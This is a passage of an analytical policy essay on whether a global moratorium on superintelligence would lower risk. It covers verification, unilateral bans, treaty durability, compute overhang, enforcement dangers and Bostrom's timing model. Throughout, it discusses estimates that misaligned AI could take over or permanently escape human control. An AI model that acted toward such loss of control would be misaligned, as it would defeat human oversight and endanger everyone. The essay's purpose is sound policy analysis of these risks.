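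Governments could get better at detecting cheating before they agree on anything else. A register of chips, or inspectors in each other's largest data centres, would not commit them to a halt, but would make cheating on a later one less likely to succeed. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". A government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous could still want inspections, if only to see what its rival is doing.

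Lowering the value of winning may be harder. States could share the benefits of approved AI, as the Montreal Protocol's richer members shared the cost of new chemicals, or limit how many chips each could own so that neither side expected to dominate. Both measures would be easier to agree on while the two countries were roughly level. If the American lead grew to several years, the United States would have little reason to give it up, and if AI began to speed up AI research sharply, even a short head start might be decisive.

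### One country acting alone

Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders-Casar bill would start the pause without waiting for one. It would also require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere, and would make export controls part of that policy.

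An American ban alone would probably delay superintelligence by a year or two rather than prevent it. Chinese companies are only months behind, though they would have to finish without American models to copy. Even a two-year delay would hardly change the chance that superintelligence arrives this century. A British ban would delay it less, although it would affect Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

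The better argument for acting alone is that it can lead to an agreement. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning them opened for signature within three years. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Each step made the later treaty easier to negotiate, partly because American officials were asking others to do what their own country had already done. But the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and kept making the weapons.

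The United States could risk giving up its biological weapons unilaterally in 1969 because it kept its nuclear weapons. A country that stopped developing superintelligence first would have no comparable protection if its rival cheated. Congress could limit the danger by passing a ban that took effect only once China had adopted an equivalent one and both countries had let inspectors in. This would set a weaker example than stopping first, but China would know in advance what it would get for agreeing, which the present bill does not specify.

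## Would a moratorium lower the risk on balance?

If the United States and China signed an agreement like MIRI's and brought in everyone else, nobody would build superintelligence while it held, so the risk of a misaligned one destroying the biosphere would be close to zero. Whether the world would be safer in the end would also depend on how long the halt lasted, what happened afterwards, and what harm it did in the meantime.

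### The case for a halt

Several heads of AI companies fear superintelligence but work towards it anyway, because they expect a rival to get there if they don't. According to the British peer Lord Hunt in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. An enforced global halt would meet that condition.

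A moratorium would also give alignment researchers more time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% if political will to prevent it is very strong and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Gan uses an example by the AI Futures Project in which this period takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. In Gan's model, that chance falls to 2% if a company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its usual schedule, with its spare computers still working on safety.

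That result depends on how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a company using all its computers for safety research could halve the danger of every later model in about three months. If the research is about 30% less productive than that, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive it is.

A moratorium might give researchers less useful time than Gan's year, because they could not train stronger models to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can examine the system that worries them. He favors developing AI quickly up to AGI, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

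In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a plan to stop at the last moment could stop too late. Miotti adds in *Persuasion* that better algorithms and smaller chips may make monitoring impossible within a few years. Bostrom is probably right that late research is more productive, but his plan requires people to recognise the right moment and all stop at once, which would be hard to arrange quickly.

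A halt might also appeal to people who aren't worried about misalignment. Scher and colleagues say it would help prevent mass unemployment, AI-designed weapons, and wars started by countries afraid of falling behind. It would do less about existing dangers, since people could keep using present models, some of which are very good at hacking.

### How long would it hold?

A moratorium can collapse in any year because a government cheats, withdraws or loses interest. If the chance of collapse is 2% a year, the moratorium has a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of lasting 25 years and a 22% chance (0.98⁷⁴) of lasting until 2100. At 5% a year, its chance of lasting 25 years is 28%.

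Research progress before the collapse therefore matters a great deal. The last three columns of the table show how much of the original risk would remain by 2100 if someone built superintelligence as soon as the moratorium collapsed. The original risk is the chance of catastrophe if someone built superintelligence today.

| Chance of collapse each year | Still stands after 25 years | Still stands in 2100 | Risk left if research achieves nothing | Risk left if danger falls 1% a year | Risk left if danger falls 10% a year |
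|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 48% | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| 2% | 60% | 22% | 78% | 60% | 16% |
| 5% | 28% | 2% | 98% | 83% | 33% |

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 10% without a moratorium, and expects a moratorium to have a 2% chance of collapsing each year, would estimate the risk with one at 7.8% if safety research made no progress and 1.6% if research cut the danger by a tenth every year. In the first case, the moratorium would mostly postpone the catastrophe, which still has some value for everyone who would live in the meantime.

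Nobody knows the chance of collapse. The American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 lasted 32 years, which is roughly consistent with a 2% yearly chance of collapse (even odds of lasting 34 years), but one treaty is weak evidence. The chance may also rise with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a cheater could reach the frontier faster the longer the pause lasts. In its example, the weaker country would need 12 months at the start and under 6 two years later. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months. MIRI's draft could avoid much of the problem by capping chip production.

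### Would progress afterwards be more dangerous?

Bostrom warns that chips and ideas could pile up during a halt and lead to explosive progress when it ended. If computing power kept doubling every six months, it would grow a millionfold in ten years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 59,000 over the same period. Companies would probably buy far fewer chips if they couldn't train new models, but finding better algorithms takes little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that even a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the past techniques it examined.

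A pile-up of chips during a pause could lower the risk in Gan's model. He distinguishes the danger of running a capable model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A company that pauses for a year at the start of the 18 months returns with four times as many chips and gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. If the pause begins after about month 13, the chance rises, because the company spends the year running a model that is already dangerous.

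But Gan assumes that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed, and acknowledges that the result could reverse if fast steps are worse. They probably are, because people find faults by watching one model before they build the next, and a sudden jump leaves less time for that. So the objection survives, but it applies much more if the halt collapses than if governments end it by agreement, since an agreement lets them raise the training limit a little at a time and watch what happens. At a 2% yearly risk of collapse, there is a 40% chance that the halt collapses within 25 years.

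### Would careless developers carry on?

A pause could shift AI development towards less careful companies, less cooperative states or secret military projects, which a national security exemption would allow to continue. Gan similarly finds that when only one country slows down, some rules that lower the leading country's own risk raise the world's risk, because its rival catches up late, when models are most dangerous.

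This is a good argument against a long pause by one country, and MIRI agrees that such a pause would accomplish little. Under a global halt, only cheaters and countries that refused to join would continue, and most of them would have trouble getting enough chips.

A complete halt, however, would be more vulnerable to secret projects than a slowdown. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under the plan, the United States and China would continue development slowly and let each other check it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, say that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. Under a complete halt, the open projects would stop advancing, so even a slow secret project would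 eventually overtake everyone.

Plan A avoids that problem, but superintelligence still arrives on a schedule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and the group puts the chance of adopting something like it at only 5 to 20%.

### Could enforcing it lead to war or tyranny?

To enforce a halt, governments would have to inspect data centres, keep track of researchers, and perhaps bomb a country that refused to stop. Bostrom fears that the organisations doing this could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also thinks a tightly enforced ban might become permanent by accident, because those in charge could always find a reason to wait longer.

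Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but think the present path is worse because between one and ten people would probably control the first superintelligence, with almost no public oversight. This reply works only if those people could control the superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt. It is still a fair reply to critics who expect alignment to succeed.

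The threat to liberty also grows the longer the halt lasts, because better algorithms would eventually force governments either to monitor home computers or to give up the ban. Limits on research would delay that choice but would also restrict liberty.

War is the more immediate danger to human life. If enforcing a moratorium added 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of nuclear war, a 25-year halt would add about 2.5 points. A nuclear war could kill billions of people, but complex life would probably recover, as it did after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. People who worry mainly about human deaths therefore have more reason to fear enforcement than people who worry mainly about the biosphere.

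### The lives a halt might cost

About 62 million people die each year. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and works out how long a delay would be best for people alive today.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately then gives people a longer life on average than never building it if

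(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it goes badly. This holds for any p below 97%.

Waiting makes sense if safety research is lowering p quickly enough. Bostrom assumes that p falls from its starting value p₀ by a fixed percentage each year. The best time to wait is

t = ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly chances of dying before and after, and r is the rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). A zero or negative answer means building at once. The table applies the formula to three starting risks. With no safety progress, the 97% threshold applies instead.

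| Starting risk | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Build at once | Build at once | Build at once | Build at once |
| 10% | Build at once | Build at once | Build at once | Wait 1.6 years |
| 90% | Build at once | Wait 26 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 4.7 years |

The arithmetic behind the first entry in the bottom row is right, though the result seems absurd. A 10% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 140 years, compared with 40 if superintelligence is never built.

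The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400-year life expectancy. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a threshold of 33% instead of 97% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's equations imply a threshold of about 44%. He also says the best waiting time could be much longer if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence.

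A moratorium would leave some of these benefits available. MIRI's draft allows specialised medical AI, and Rodriguez and Cox report that AI frozen at its present abilities would, over twenty years, transform the economy about as much as the internet did. Neither kind of AI is likely to end ageing soon.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and ignores what they want. He thinks most people would not accept even a small chance of everyone dying in return for a very long life, and that nobody should take that risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

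Haggstrom seems right about what most people would choose. Bostrom's model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain, if the survivors get their 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would accept that bargain. But many people might accept a 1% risk to save their dying parents, and people who are old or ill have better reasons than others to accept a higher risk. Bostrom says he leaves future generations for later work and that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

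### Other threats

Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would remain threats during a moratorium, which would also delay any help that an aligned superintelligence might give in defending against them. But Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that superintelligence would also speed up the discovery of new ways to cause destruction. He doubts that defences would keep pace, because they often require changes across society, as fire codes did. A moratorium would give institutions more time to catch up.

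In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk from launching superintelligence against the risks people face while they wait, and was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Roughly, extending a halt by a year is worthwhile as long as research during that year lowers the risk of launching by more than the chance of disaster from other causes.

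The same rule fits Bostrom's model, except that the risk of waiting there is each person's own 2.5% chance of dying. People who care most about humanity's whole future would instead use the much smaller chance of human extinction from other causes. Those who care most about other species would use the even smaller chance that something else destroys the biosphere.

The next table compares the three, assuming that research cuts the danger by 10% a year and the halt is certain to hold. Each starting risk is the chance that superintelligence built today would destroy what the person cares about. The yearly risks in the last two rows are illustrative.

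| Main concern | Yearly risk while waiting | Starting risk 0.1% | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5% | No wait | No wait | 15 years |
| Humanity's future | 0.1% | No wait | 22 years | 43 years |
| Other complex life | 0.001% | 22 years | 66 years | 87 years |

### Starting from 0.1%, 10% or 90%

A moratorium can't remove more risk than there would be without it. For someone who puts the danger at 0.1%, it can remove at most 0.1 percentage points. If enforcement carried a 0.01% yearly chance of an equally bad disaster, a 25-year halt would add about 0.25 points, more than it could remove. This person should oppose a global halt and support less drastic measures, such as testing and inspections.

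But that person's 0.1% must already account for the chance of being wrong. Even a 5% chance that people who say 90% are right would raise it to about 4.6%.

If the risk is 10%, the case for a moratorium depends on values and on the speed of research. If the moratorium has a 2% chance of collapsing each year and research cuts the danger by a tenth each year, it removes 8.4 percentage points of risk. That is far more than the 2.5 points from nuclear war in the earlier example, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. On these assumptions, anyone who cares about future generations should favour a halt. Someone who cares only about the lifespans of people alive now might still want superintelligence soon. If research achieves nothing, the halt removes only 2.2 points by 2100, and the risk of nuclear war alone could cancel that.

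If the risk is 90%, almost everyone should want a halt. But the same moratorium would still leave a 14% risk by 2100 with good research, and 70% with none. If research lowered the danger by only 1% a year, someone who cared about humanity's future should want to wait about 230 years, and a treaty with a 2% yearly chance of collapse has about a 1% chance of lasting that long. For a pessimist, then, a moratorium is enough only if the treaty is unusually durable or alignment becomes much easier than the pessimist expects.

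People who care mainly about other species would lose the least from a long moratorium, because cures for human diseases would help few wild animals. But people would keep clearing forests and warming the climate during it. An aligned superintelligence might help repair that damage, or it might obey owners who wanted the land for solar panels.
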